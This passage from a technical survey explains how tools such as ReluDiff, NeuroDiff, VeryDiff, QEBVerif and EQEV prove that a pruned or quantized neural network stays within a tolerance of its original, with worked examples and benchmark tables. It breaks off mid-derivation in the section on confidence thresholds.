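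Adding a symbol for every unstable neuron would take too much computation, because each symbol enlarges the matrices that NeuroDiff multiplies. A symbol in a later layer would also have to refer to symbols from earlier layers, which NeuroDiff does not allow. When it adds a symbol, it first replaces any older symbols in that neuron's formula with their bounds, which prevents further cancellation. It therefore adds symbols only for the earliest unstable neurons, whose errors have the most layers to grow. To set the limit, it counts the unstable neurons in each layer, divides the count for layer k by k, and adds the results. With 20 unstable neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second, it would add at most 35 symbols.

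Paulsen and Wang measured how much each idea contributes. The table shows the smallest ε that a single pass can prove for their two-input example, and the average for a digit-reading network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. In the digit-network tests, each pixel could change by up to 3 or up to 8 units. For these tests, they upgraded ReluDiff with NeuroDiff's method of bounding each network separately, so that only the treatment of the difference varied.

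| Method | Two-input example | Digit network, ±3 | Digit network, ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | 21.83 | not reported | not reported |
| ReluDiff | 3.11 | 0.59 | 3.80 |
| Tilted bounds only | 1.97 | 0.42 | 2.39 |
| Added symbols only | not reported | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| NeuroDiff (both) | 1.65 | 0.20 | 1.30 |

On the larger region, the added symbols barely tighten the bound on their own but cut it nearly in half when combined with tilted bounds. This is probably because a symbol helps only if it is kept until it can cancel. ReluDiff's rules discard it at the next unstable neuron, and larger regions have more unstable neurons, while tilted bounds keep part of it.

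### VeryDiff: differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, gives every approximation error its own symbol and keeps that symbol to the end. It does this with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity with a formula of the form

c + g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + … + gₙtₙ,

where c and the g's are fixed numbers and each symbol t can take any value from −1 to 1. The coefficients that belong to one symbol, collected across all the quantities, form a generator. The smallest and largest values of a quantity are easy to read off: c minus the sum of the sizes of its g's, and c plus that sum.

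A zonotope is more precise than a box because its quantities share symbols. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1, so that x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5t₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5t₂. Then x₁ + x₂ is 1 + 0.5t₁ + 0.5t₂, between 0 and 2, while x₁ − x₂ is 0.5t₁ − 0.5t₂, between −1 and 1. A box with those ranges contains the point (2, 1), but the zonotope excludes it because a sum of 2 requires t₂ = 1 and a difference of 1 requires t₂ = −1.

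The affine step is exact for zonotopes because multiplying by weights and adding biases only changes the coefficients. Each quantity has one formula instead of separate lower and upper bounds, so the verifier does not have to swap bounds when a weight is negative. At an unstable neuron, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them.

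VeryDiff tracks three zonotopes: one for the values in f, one for the values in f′, and a differential zonotope for their difference. All three share the symbols that describe the input. The differential zonotope also shares the symbols introduced by approximating f and f′, and has some of its own. For any input, one choice of values for all the symbols reproduces the value in f, the value in f′ and their difference. Athavale and colleagues point out that without this alignment, the differential zonotope would be no tighter than the zonotope of f minus that of f′.

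The nine states of a pair of neurons then work out as follows.

- **Both neurons stable:** VeryDiff uses the exact formula (0, d, a or −a′) and adds no error.
- **One inactive, one unstable:** it copies the unstable neuron's approximation from that network's own zonotope, with its existing symbol, and changes the sign if the unstable neuron is in f′. ReluDiff would pass on a plain interval here.
- **One active, one unstable:** it starts from d and corrects for the inputs on which the unstable neuron is off. With f unstable, the correction is + max(0, −a). With f′ unstable, it is − max(0, −a′). Approximating the correction takes one new symbol, which belongs to the differential zonotope alone.
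- **Both unstable:** it encloses everything between 0 and d in a strip and adds one new symbol, again only in the differential zonotope.

Paulsen and Wang's first neuron shows how much the rule for two unstable neurons tightens the bounds. With x₁ = 2t₁ and x₂ = 2t₂, the neuron's input is a = 3.8t₁ − 3.8t₂ in f and a′ = 4t₁ − 4t₂ in f′. The ReLU is approximated by 0.5a + 1.9 + 1.9t₃ in f and by 0.5a′ + 2 + 2t₄ in f′. Subtracting these gives 0.5d − 0.1 + 1.9t₃ − 2t₄, where d = a − a′, which ranges from −4.2 to 4.0. The inputs nearly cancel, but the approximation errors have separate symbols, t₃ and t₄, so their ranges add. VeryDiff's rule gives 0.5d + 0.2t₅, which ranges from −0.4 to 0.4.

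This is the same pair of tilted planes that NeuroDiff finds, except that the leftover uncertainty automatically gets its own symbol, t₅. VeryDiff adds such a symbol at every such neuron in every layer, without NeuroDiff's limit and without erasing earlier symbols.

The zonotope also has a drawback, because the two sides of its strip must be parallel. If d ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, the difference after the ReLU must stay in that range. NeuroDiff's planes stay within it because each has its own slope, but VeryDiff's strip reaches from −0.5 to 0.5. VeryDiff can therefore be looser than NeuroDiff at an individual neuron, and its advantage comes from errors that later cancel. On the benchmarks, which a later section covers, this advantage outweighs the looser bounds at individual neurons.

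At the output, VeryDiff computes the smallest and largest value of each difference. If none exceeds ε in absolute value, the networks are ε-equivalent on the region. The soundness proof goes layer by layer. The differential zonotope contains the true difference at the input, where that difference is zero, and every affine or ReLU step preserves this containment. Athavale and colleagues have since adapted the method to compare one network's outputs on two inputs, and they checked the core of their soundness proof in Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

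### Splitting the input region

When the bound is larger than ε, ReluDiff tests a fixed number of inputs and reports a counterexample if it finds one. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and analyses each half. NeuroDiff skips the search for counterexamples and returns only "verified" or "undetermined". In all three tools, the claim holds for the whole region if it holds for every piece. The pieces are independent, so several processors can share the work.

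Splitting the input range directly tightens the bounds on whatever depends on it. It can also make unstable neurons stable, which removes their approximation error. For example, the neuron max(0, 2.1x) is unstable for x from −1 to 1. After a split at 0, it is inactive on the left half, where it equals 0, and active on the right half, where it equals 2.1x.

How much a split tightens the bounds depends on which input the tool splits. Paulsen and colleagues give the example max(0, 5x₁) + max(0, 2x₂) − max(0, x₂), where x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The first pass gives the range [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ doesn't narrow this range, because the first neuron is always active and the other two stay unstable. Splitting x₂ at zero makes those two stable and narrows the range to the exact answer, [5, 16].

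Verifiers for single networks often choose the input that influences the output most. This can be the wrong choice when comparing two networks, because an input may strongly influence both outputs in nearly the same way. ReluDiff instead estimates how fast the difference between the outputs changes with each input and multiplies that rate by the width of the input's range. In one of Paulsen and colleagues' examples, the ordinary score is 1.65 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which favours x₁. The score based on the difference is 0.15 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, because the networks' weights differ most on x₂. VeryDiff computes a similar estimate during its forward pass through the network.

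The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. Splitting therefore works better for networks with few inputs, or for regions in which few inputs vary. VeryDiff drops the symbol of any input that stays fixed, which speeds up proofs where only selected pixels change.

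### Why splitting inputs does not make VeryDiff complete

Paulsen and colleagues cite a result that finitely many splits can make interval analysis of a ReLU network as accurate as desired. Teuber and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee completeness because VeryDiff splits only along the input axes. These statements are compatible, because a bound can come as close as desired to the right answer without reaching it.

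Consider two networks with inputs between −1 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁)

f′(x₁, x₂) = −max(0, 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂) − max(0, 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁)

Their difference is 1 − ½|x₁ − x₂|, which lies between 0 and 1, so they are ε-equivalent for ε = 1. The neurons switch on and off along the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. However finely a tool divides the square along the axes, some boxes still straddle that line and their neurons remain unstable. For a box of side w centred on the line, VeryDiff's rules give an upper bound of 1 + w/2. Halving w halves the excess over 1 but never removes it. Since there is also no counterexample to find, the tool would keep splitting forever.

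Splitting on a neuron instead of an input solves this problem. In the example, treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ as separate cases makes every neuron stable, which gives the exact answer immediately. A network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons, so a tool that can split on every unstable neuron will eventually finish, although there may be an enormous number of combinations.

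The true difference rarely equals ε exactly in practice, but proofs also take a lot of computation when the two are close. In the example, proving the claim for ε = 1.001 takes about 1,000 boxes along the diagonal, each with side 0.002 or less. An engineer who can accept a slightly larger ε may save a great deal of computing time.

### Lining up a pruned network with its original

All three tools need a one-to-one pairing of neurons, which pruning breaks when it deletes whole neurons. Li and colleagues describe ReluDiff and NeuroDiff as incompatible with this kind of pruning. Paulsen and Wang had already described a workaround, which is to keep the neuron and set all its incoming weights to zero. Teuber and colleagues similarly add rows of zeros to the narrower layer until the widths match, a technique they credit to VeriPrune, a tool for pruned networks. The bias must also be zero, because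 a positive bias would make the neuron output a nonzero constant.

With a zero row added, the ordinary rules apply. The neuron in f′ always outputs zero, so the difference after the ReLU is the neuron's whole activation in f. In the two-input example, deleting the first neuron and leaving the other unrounded makes f − f′ equal to max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), which reaches 9.3 on the box, compared with a difference of at most 1.7 from rounding all four weights.

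SimCert's dummy neurons always output zero, so their outgoing weights can have any value. Li and colleagues give them the original outgoing weights and also keep the original weights for all the remaining neurons. In each such layer, W − W′ and b − b′ are therefore zero, and the affine step reduces to W times the old difference. The only remaining source of error is the activation of the deleted neurons.

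That shortcut is valid only if pruning left the remaining weights unchanged, which Li and colleagues state as their premise, but retraining changes them. Suppose the original network computes f(x) = max(0, x) + 0.2·max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, with a separate neuron for each term. Pruning deletes the second neuron, and retraining raises the output weight of the first from 1 to 1.5. The two networks now differ by up to 0.3. SimCert's alignment, as published, would restore the old weight of 1 and bound the difference by 0.2, so it could certify ε = 0.25 even though the actual difference exceeds it. If retraining had raised the weight to 1.2 instead, the networks would be identical, but the same procedure would still give a bound of 0.2.

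So the published alignment covers pruning but not pruning followed by retraining. Fixing this requires no new theory. The verifier keeps the retrained weights of f′, adds zero rows only for the deleted neurons, and uses the full affine step with the actual W − W′. SimCert already uses that step for quantized networks, and VeryDiff uses it for networks that were pruned and then retrained. SimCert's probability bounds, described in a later section, need the same fix because they come from these propagated formulas.

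### Why large weight changes erode the advantage

The error that an affine layer adds is proportional to W − W′, so the bound is tight only when the weights change little. Differential verification stops being worthwhile when the change is large.

| Weight in f (1 in f′) | ε from separate bounds | ε from tracking the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 4.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |

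The advantage falls from a factor of about 68 to a factor of 2. Part of this drop is unavoidable because the networks themselves differ more. But larger differences also widen the strips around unstable neurons, and each layer multiplies the resulting errors by its weights. If the absolute values of the weights entering each neuron sum to 5, an error of 0.001 in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu benchmark network can contribute as much as 15.6 to the output bound after six more sets of weights, if none of it cancels along the way. Teuber and colleagues list larger weight differences and accumulating ReLU approximations as reasons VeryDiff's speedups may shrink.

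The method also depends on paired neurons computing similar things. If a copy of the two-input f has its two neurons in the opposite order, along with their output weights, it computes the same function, but the method now compares unrelated neurons. Although the true difference is zero, tracking the difference with ordinary intervals gives [−26.6, 31.0], which is wider than the [−15.5, 15.5] from separate bounds. Rounding and pruning preserve the pairing. Long retraining can weaken it, and a smaller network trained from scratch to imitate f has no natural pairing with it.

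The early methods, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, were tested on very mildly compressed networks, whose weights were rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. This typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits changes weights far more, so the tightness of those early bounds does not carry over to such networks. VeryDiff was evaluated on pruned networks, some of them trained further, which is a harder test.

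## Checking the bound exactly in the device's integer arithmetic

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff treat f′ as a network with slightly different weights but activations that are still real numbers. Integer-only hardware instead rounds every activation after each layer to one of a limited set of values and clips any that are too large. A proof about the rounded weights doesn't cover these errors, which can be larger than the errors from the weights.

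### One neuron in two arithmetics

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The first hidden neuron of the reference network computes max(0, 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂). The compressed version uses fixed-point numbers, which are integers read as having a set number of binary digits after the point. Weights and activations have 4 bits, two of them fractional, so the integer q stands for q/4. Inputs are integers from 0 to 15, and for them q stands for q/16.

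For the input (9, 6), the reference network receives 9/15 = 0.6 and 6/15 = 0.4, because Zhang and colleagues scale its inputs to between 0 and 1.

1. The reference neuron computes 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.
2. The device stores the weights as the integers 5 and −1, which stand for 1.25 and −0.25.
3. It multiplies and adds integers: 5 × 9 − 1 × 6 = 39.
4. It divides by 16 to get back to the scale of the activations, which gives 2.4375, and rounds to 2.
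5. It clips the result to the range 0 to 15, which leaves 2 unchanged. This stands for 0.5.

The two neurons' outputs differ by 0.14. Rounding the weights alone gives an output of 0.65, an error of 0.01. Reading the inputs as sixteenths instead of fifteenths lowers the output to 0.609, and rounding the activation then lowers it to 0.5.

The full example has a second hidden neuron, max(0, −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂), and the output is 0.3 times the first neuron plus 0.7 times the second. Zhang and colleagues consider the nine inputs within one step of (9, 6). On these inputs, the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most 0.067. If the device rounded only the weights and kept its activations as real numbers, the maximum difference would be 0.044. A proof for ε = 0.05 that ignored activation rounding would therefore miss that the real device exceeds the tolerance at (9, 6).

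The largest error also depends on the rounding rule. At (9, 5) the neuron's sum is 40, and 40/16 = 2.5 is a tie. The figure of 0.067 assumes that the device rounds ties up. The largest error would be 0.071 if the device rounded ties to the nearest even number, and 0.095 if it dropped the fraction, as some hardware does. A certificate therefore has to specify the rounding rule as well as the bit width.

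Clipping can cause much larger errors. The largest activation the example can represent is 15/4 = 3.75, so a true value of 5 would be off by 1.25. Extra bits don't always help. In the ACAS Xu networks that Zhang and colleagues quantized, every extra bit goes to the fraction, so the maximum stays just below 4 at any bit width.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Verification for δ-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, call this a "toy" scheme, because common software doesn't restrict scales to powers of two. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also gives each set of numbers a zero point z, the integer that stands for 0. A real number r becomes round(r/s + z), clipped to the available range. A neuron with integer inputs xᵢ, integer weights wᵢ and bias b then computes

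v = z_y + (s_w·s_x/s_y)·Σᵢ (wᵢ − z_w)(xᵢ − z_x) + b,

where the subscripts w, x and y mark the scales and zero points of the weights, inputs and output. The device rounds v, clips it, and replaces anything below z_y with z_y, which is the ReLU step.

The two papers also define the input region differently. Zhang and colleagues include only inputs that the device can represent exactly as integers. Huang and colleagues include every real-valued input in the region, so their bound also covers the error from rounding the input.

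### Turning both networks into one optimisation problem

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the largest value of a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. With these whole-number variables, the inequalities can describe ReLUs and rounding exactly.

To encode y = max(0, a), suppose interval analysis has shown that a lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

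y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u·t, y ≤ a − l·(1 − t).

If t = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = a, and the first requires a ≥ 0. If t = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires a ≤ 0. Clipping is a maximum followed by a minimum, so it can be encoded the same way.

To encode q = round(v), the variable q must be an integer that satisfies

q − v ≤ 0.5 and v − q ≤ 0.5 − η,

where η is a tiny positive number. For v = 2.4375, only q = 2 satisfies both. The purpose of η is to settle ties: at v = 2.5, it rules out 2 and leaves 3. But it has a side effect, because no integer fits when v lies less than η below a tie. The solver then ignores every input that leads to such a value. In the example this is harmless if η is below 1/16, because v is always a multiple of 1/16. With real-valued inputs, a thin slice next to each rounding threshold stays unchecked, so η should be as small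 as the solver can handle reliably.

The complete problem contains one set of constraints for f and another for f′, and both use the same input variables. Maximising f′ − f and then f − f′ gives the smallest ε for which the networks are equivalent. For the nine inputs above, a solver would return 0.067 and the input (9, 6). Both papers instead fix ε, add the constraint that the outputs differ by at least ε, and check only whether a solution exists. If none exists, the claim is proved; otherwise, the solution contains a counterexample.

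A MILP solver first lets the integer variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives an upper bound on the difference. If that bound is too loose, the solver splits one integer variable's range in two and repeats the calculation for each part. Rounding makes the initial bound loose because a fractional q can lie anywhere within about half a step of v. Every neuron in f′ can then add any error up to half a step, which only further splitting can remove.

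### Logical solvers and enumeration

An alternative is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values make a logical formula true. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner used SMT for what they describe as the first complete verification method for quantized networks. Their formulas use fixed-length binary numbers, called bit-vectors, and the hardware's operations on them, such as multiplication and shifting, so the result is exact to the last bit.

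Exact checking takes a lot of computing time. Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether changing each pixel by at most 1 or 2 units could change the answer of a digit classifier with 890 neurons. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Those times were possible only because the formula added each neuron's inputs in pairs, as a balanced tree. When it added them one after another, every check at 7 bits or more exceeded a 16-hour limit.

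Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić later cut the median time to check a 6-bit digit classifier by a factor of about 560, counting only the checks that finished (*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, 2021). Most of the gain came from computing each neuron's range in advance and deleting cases that could never occur.

These experiments checked one network at a time, but a formula can include two. Giacobbe and colleagues put two copies of a network that predicts students' maths scores into one formula, and gave them students who were identical except for gender. The largest possible gap in predicted score was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. An equivalence check would need the original network f in the formula alongside the compressed one. Bit-vectors cannot represent a real-valued network, so f would need finite precision too. MILP can handle real numbers and integers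 together. Zhang and colleagues report that integer programming had already outperformed Henzinger and colleagues' SMT method on single quantized networks.

NNEquiv, the tool that Teuber and colleagues published in 2021, divides the input region into linear pieces, within which every ReLU in both networks stays either on or off. It then uses linear programming to find the largest difference between the networks' outputs on each piece. This works less well for integer arithmetic because a ReLU has only two linear parts, but an 8-bit activation has up to 256 flat steps. Henzinger and colleagues give this as the reason linear programming methods become extremely inefficient on quantized networks.

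### QEBVerif: a quick bound first, an exact check if it fails

The tool QEBVerif avoids the exact calculation where it can. Its first stage tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, much as ReluDiff does, and adds half a step in each direction to account for rounding each hidden activation. A neuron on the device has six possible states, because it can stay at zero, at its ceiling or in between, or it can move among these in three ways. The reference neuron has three states, so there are 18 combinations to handle, compared with ReluDiff's nine.

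The first stage uses either plain intervals or symbolic ones, which usually give tighter bounds but take longer. If the bound is still larger than ε, the second stage encodes both networks as a MILP problem. It uses the ranges from the first stage to remove unnecessary 0-or-1 variables, and can add the bounds on each neuron's difference as extra constraints.

The small example shows why the second stage is needed. For the 49 inputs within three steps of (9, 6), with ε = 0.2, the interval version puts the difference f′ − f between −0.245 and 0.118, and the symbolic version puts it between −0.197 and 0.205. Neither range lies within ±0.2, so neither proves the claim. Calculating all 49 differences gives a true range of −0.152 to 0.002, so the claim holds, and an exact check would prove it.

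Zhang and colleagues tested the first stage on an ACAS Xu network quantized to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, with 8-bit inputs. For each radius r, measured in input steps, they tested 25 claims, one for each combination of five input points and five values of ε from 0.05 to 0.4. The table shows how many claims each method proved. The symbolic version took about one to two seconds per claim.

| Bits | Separate bounds, r = 3 | Symbolic difference, r = 3 | Symbolic difference, r = 6 | Symbolic difference, r = 13 | Symbolic difference, r = 26 |
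|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

At 4 bits, bounding the networks separately worked better than tracking the difference. Half a step is then 0.125, and this error grows as it passes through six hidden layers. At 10 bits, half a step is only about 0.002. The first stage also worked poorly on larger regions. Zhang and colleagues tried it on the input regions of 16 published ACAS Xu properties, and it proved claims in only one.

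The test on handwritten digits used 30 images, let each pixel change by up to 3 units, and set ε between 1 and 8, which gave 150 claims for each network and bit width. At 8 bits, the symbolic version proved 136 claims for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, in 1.35 seconds on average. For a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved 27 and took more than four and a half minutes on each.

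Zhang and colleagues then ran both stages on 2,700 claims, leaving out the largest digit network and the two largest ACAS Xu radii. Each claim had a one-hour time limit.

| Method | Claims settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic difference only | 1,625 | 60.19% |
| With the exact check | 2,313 | 85.67% |
| With the exact check and difference constraints | 2,392 | 88.59% |

The first row counts only proofs, but the exact check can also settle a claim by finding a counterexample. The remaining 308 claims were still undecided after an hour, although the method is complete in theory. Like NeuroDiff's code, the tool bounds only one output. It bounds the score for the class that the reference network predicts, so its ACAS Xu certificates leave the other four scores unbounded.

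A simpler way to settle the ACAS Xu claims is to run both networks on every input in the region, which requires no solver. The region contains only integer inputs, so a box with r = 3 has 7⁵ = 16,807 of them and a box with r = 13 has about 14.3 million. Even the full range of five 8-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, a large but possible calculation. This doesn't work for images, where changing 784 pixels by up to 3 units gives 7⁷⁸⁴ combinations. It also doesn't cover sensor readings that fall between two integer inputs, which f would receive unrounded and f′ would first round.

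### EQEV: splitting the problem across hundreds of processors

Huang and colleagues' tool, EQEV, encodes PyTorch's own quantization scheme and bounds every output. It divides each problem in two steps.

The first step splits the claim into separate problems, one for each way it can fail. A classifier with ten outputs can violate ε-equivalence in 20 ways, because each output of f′ can be too high or too low. The networks are ε-equivalent if none of the 20 problems has a solution.

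In the second step, EQEV splits any problem that is still unsolved after a set time. It divides the possible integer values of the relevant output of f′ into up to 14 ranges and starts a new problem for each. It leaves the original problem running in case it is nearly finished. EQEV also runs several copies of the solver with different settings on each problem at once, since a small change in settings can greatly change the running time.

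Other parallel verifiers divide the problem by whether individual ReLUs are on or off. Huang and colleagues found this ineffective for quantized networks. Splitting on nine ReLUs creates 512 subproblems, more than their 336 processors could run at once. Even with every ReLU fixed, a quantized network isn't linear, because the rounding steps remain.

The experiments used 100 digit images per setting, a 30-minute limit per image, and values of ε close to the true maximum difference, where the problem is hardest. The table shows how many images remained unsettled for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons when each pixel could change by up to 4 units.

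| Method | ε = 1.7 | ε = 1.9 | ε = 2.1 | ε = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solver, 20 threads | 97 | 86 | 46 | 18 |
| Splitting on ReLUs, 336 processors | 100 | 85 | 46 | 16 |
| EQEV, 336 processors | 36 | 61 | 25 | 6 |

The ReLU-splitting method had as many processors as EQEV, so hardware alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the networks are small, and each unsettled image used up to 168 processor-hours. When the network had a second hidden layer of 100 neurons, EQEV left 35 images unsettled at ε = 1.7 and 92 at ε = 2.3.

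As with splitting the input region, values of ε further from the true maximum were much easier to check. For the network with one hidden layer, EQEV found counterexamples for all 100 images at ε = 1 and proved all 100 claims at ε = 3. The proofs took 2,633 seconds in total, about 26 seconds each.

Huang and colleagues also ran a rough comparison of EQEV with QEBVerif on networks with two hidden layers. At ε = 1.7, QEBVerif left 85 images unsettled and EQEV left 35. At ε = 2.3, QEBVerif left 62 and EQEV left 92. These figures don't show which method is better, because the networks had different weights, quantization schemes and input scaling, and QEBVerif's solver had only 20 threads.

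When Huang and colleagues let the pixels take any value, EQEV found inputs on which the outputs of the original and compressed versions differed by at least 20, both for the network with one hidden layer and for two small convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to PyTorch choosing its scales from training data. Images unlike that data probably produce activations above the ceiling, and the device clips them.

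### How hard the exact problem is

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The corresponding questions about real-valued ReLU networks are in NP or coNP, and researchers generally believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than any in those two classes.

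The proof starts from logical formulas with alternating conditions, such as "for every a there is a b for which the formula is true". If k of the variables are "for every" variables, they can take 2ᵏ combinations of values. The proof builds neurons with 2ᵏ bits each, so that one neuron can store a variable's value in every combination. Operations that act on all the bits in parallel then check every combination at once. The width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits to write down, so the network's description stays short even though its neurons are very wide.

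Real devices have nothing like this, since their activations have about 8 bits. When the width is fixed and the inputs are integers, a counterexample is short and running both networks confirms it quickly, so deciding whether one exists is still in NP. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their proof also allows more complicated specifications than the linear inequalities used in practice. Their theorem is evidence that bit-exact verification is harder in general, but it doesn't explain why tools are slow on 8-bit networks.

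### Why more bits can be worse

A proof for a 6-bit network may not cover the 8-bit version, as Giacobbe and colleagues showed. They built a small network that is robust to every small change to a certain input when its numbers have one or three fractional bits, but not when they have two. This happens because rounding can move a value up at one precision and down at another. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the decision boundary is at 0.3, only the two-bit value falls on the wrong side.

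The same applies to ε-equivalence. Let f(x) = 0.3·max(0, x) + 0.6·max(0, x) for x between 0 and 1, and round only the weights. With one fractional bit, both weights become 0.5, and the largest error is 0.1. With two fractional bits, they become 0.25 and 0.5, and the largest error rises to 0.15. The coarser network is closer to f because its two rounding errors partly cancel. A certificate for ε = 0.12 would therefore be valid for the coarser network but not for the finer one.

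More bits usually make the network more robust. Of the 244 digit images for which Giacobbe and colleagues had complete results, the 6-bit network classified 69.7% correctly despite any small change to the image, and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks each classified 91.4%. But some images were safe at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

Verifying the real-valued network instead was also unreliable. At 6 bits, 25% of the images were safe for the real-valued network but vulnerable for the quantized one, and another 3.3% were vulnerable for the real-valued network but safe for the quantized one. At 10 bits, each kind of mismatch affected 0.4% of the images. An engineer who changes the bit width therefore needs a new proof, even if the change adds precision.

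## Proving that both networks choose the same class

The methods described so far limit how far each score can move. When a device uses only the class, the question is whether one score can overtake another. A one-input classifier shows what a proof has to exclude. Let h = max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = (10h, 5) and f′(x) = (9h, 5),

where compression has changed the weight 10 to 9. The reference network f chooses class 1 when x is above 0.5, but f′ does so only when x is above about 0.556. At x = 0.52 the scores are (5.2, 5) and (4.68, 5), so the two networks choose different classes.

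### A linear program for every pair of classes

Teuber and colleagues search for such inputs with linear programming. They start from VeryDiff's three zonotopes, which describe the scores of f, the scores of f′ and the difference D between them. The variables of the program are the zonotopes' symbols, each between −1 and 1. For a class k and another class j, the program is:

maximise f′ⱼ − f′ₖ

subject to fₖ ≥ fₗ + m for every class l other than k,

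and f = f′ + D.

For plain Top-1 equivalence, m is 0. The first constraint keeps only the cases in which f chooses class k. The second makes the three zonotopes describe the same pair of outputs. The maximum is the largest amount by which the output for class j could exceed the output for class k in f′.

If this maximum is at most 0 for every pair of classes, the networks are Top-1 equivalent on the region. For any input in the region, let k be the class that f chooses. Because the zonotopes are sound, some choice of symbols reproduces the true scores of both networks on that input, and this choice satisfies both constraints. The true value of f′ⱼ − f′ₖ therefore cannot exceed the maximum. If the maximum is at most 0 for every j, no class scores higher than k in f′. Checking every k covers every input because f always chooses some class. If f cannot choose k anywhere in the region, the constraints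 may have no solution, in which case the pairs that start with k need no further checking.

If the maximum is 0, j can still tie with k in f′. The definition counts a tie as agreement, but a device that breaks ties in favour of j would give a different answer.

Five classes require 20 programs, and ten digit classes require 90. Programs with the same k share their constraints, so the solver can start each one from the solution to the previous one.

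A positive maximum may be a false alarm. In the example, the zonotope encloses h between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, expressed as h = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25s with a symbol s. The hidden neuron is the same in both networks, so the second constraint forces both to use the same value of h. For k = 1 and j = 2, the program maximises 5 − 9h subject to 10h ≥ 5, which gives 0.5. The solver might return x = 0.5, where f has a tie and f′ chooses class 2, or x = 0, where both networks choose class 2. VeryDiff therefore runs both networks on the returned input. If they agree, it splits the region and tries again.

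### Why a bound on the difference rarely helps

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference slowed their Top-1 checks down, although they had expected a tight bound on it to make these programs much easier to settle.

The result can be illustrated by plotting the two networks' possible scores in a plane. One shape contains the outputs of f and another contains those of f′. Each output of f′ must also equal a point in the first shape plus an allowed difference between the networks. But adding all the allowed differences can enlarge the first shape until it covers the one already computed for f′, and then the bound rules nothing out. The bound becomes useful if f's first score is known to be at least 0.6, because the differences allowed in this example are then too small to stop f′'s first score from being positive. The requirement on f is stricter than the one on f′, and the extra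 0.6 allows for the difference between the networks' outputs.

The same argument can be stated using the lead of class k over class j, which is fₖ − fⱼ in the reference network. Suppose compression reduces this lead by at most e. Top-1 equivalence assumes that the lead is at least 0 in f, which guarantees only that it is at least −e in f′. Proving agreement this way therefore requires e to be 0 or less, meaning that compression never reduces k's lead over j. The program for the opposite pair requires that compression never reduces j's lead over k. Both conditions hold only if compression leaves the lead unchanged on every input.

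This limitation applies to any method that reduces the difference to a fixed range. Teuber and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of every abstract domain, meaning every type of set that a verifier might use to enclose values, such as intervals or zonotopes. That claim is too strong, because some domains also record how the difference depends on the input.

Suppose compression had changed both numbers in the example, so that f′(x) = (9h, 4.5). The lead of class 1 is 10h − 5 in f and 9h − 4.5 in f′, which is 0.9 times as large, so the two networks always choose the same class. The change in the lead is h − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. This range alone guarantees only that the lead in f′ is at least −0.5 when f chooses class 1. VeryDiff's zonotopes use the same h for both networks, so both programs have a maximum of 0 and the proof succeeds in one pass. If each network has its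 own symbol for h, the first pass gives a maximum of 4.5 and proves nothing, although splitting the region at x = 0 would fix this.

Differential reasoning can help prove plain Top-1 equivalence even when the difference takes both signs. This rarely applies, because compression seldom leaves a decision boundary exactly where it was.

The remaining case is a region with no boundary in it, such as a small ball around a clear image. Suppose the analysis of f shows that class k leads by at least 3 everywhere in the region, and compression reduces the lead by at most 0.4. The lead in f′ is then at least 2.6. But f′ is nearly the same as f, so analysing it separately will usually give a lead of about 3. Bounding the difference takes time and adds little, so the conclusion of Teuber and colleagues holds as a practical rule.

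### How a confidence threshold restores the advantage

δ-Top-1 equivalence supplies the slack that plain Top-1 equivalence lacks, because it covers only inputs on which f's softmax confidence is at least δ. A confident network must have a clear lead. If class k has confidence of at least δ, then

e^(zₖ) ≥ δ · Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),

where z is the vector of scores. Moving the term for k to the left gives

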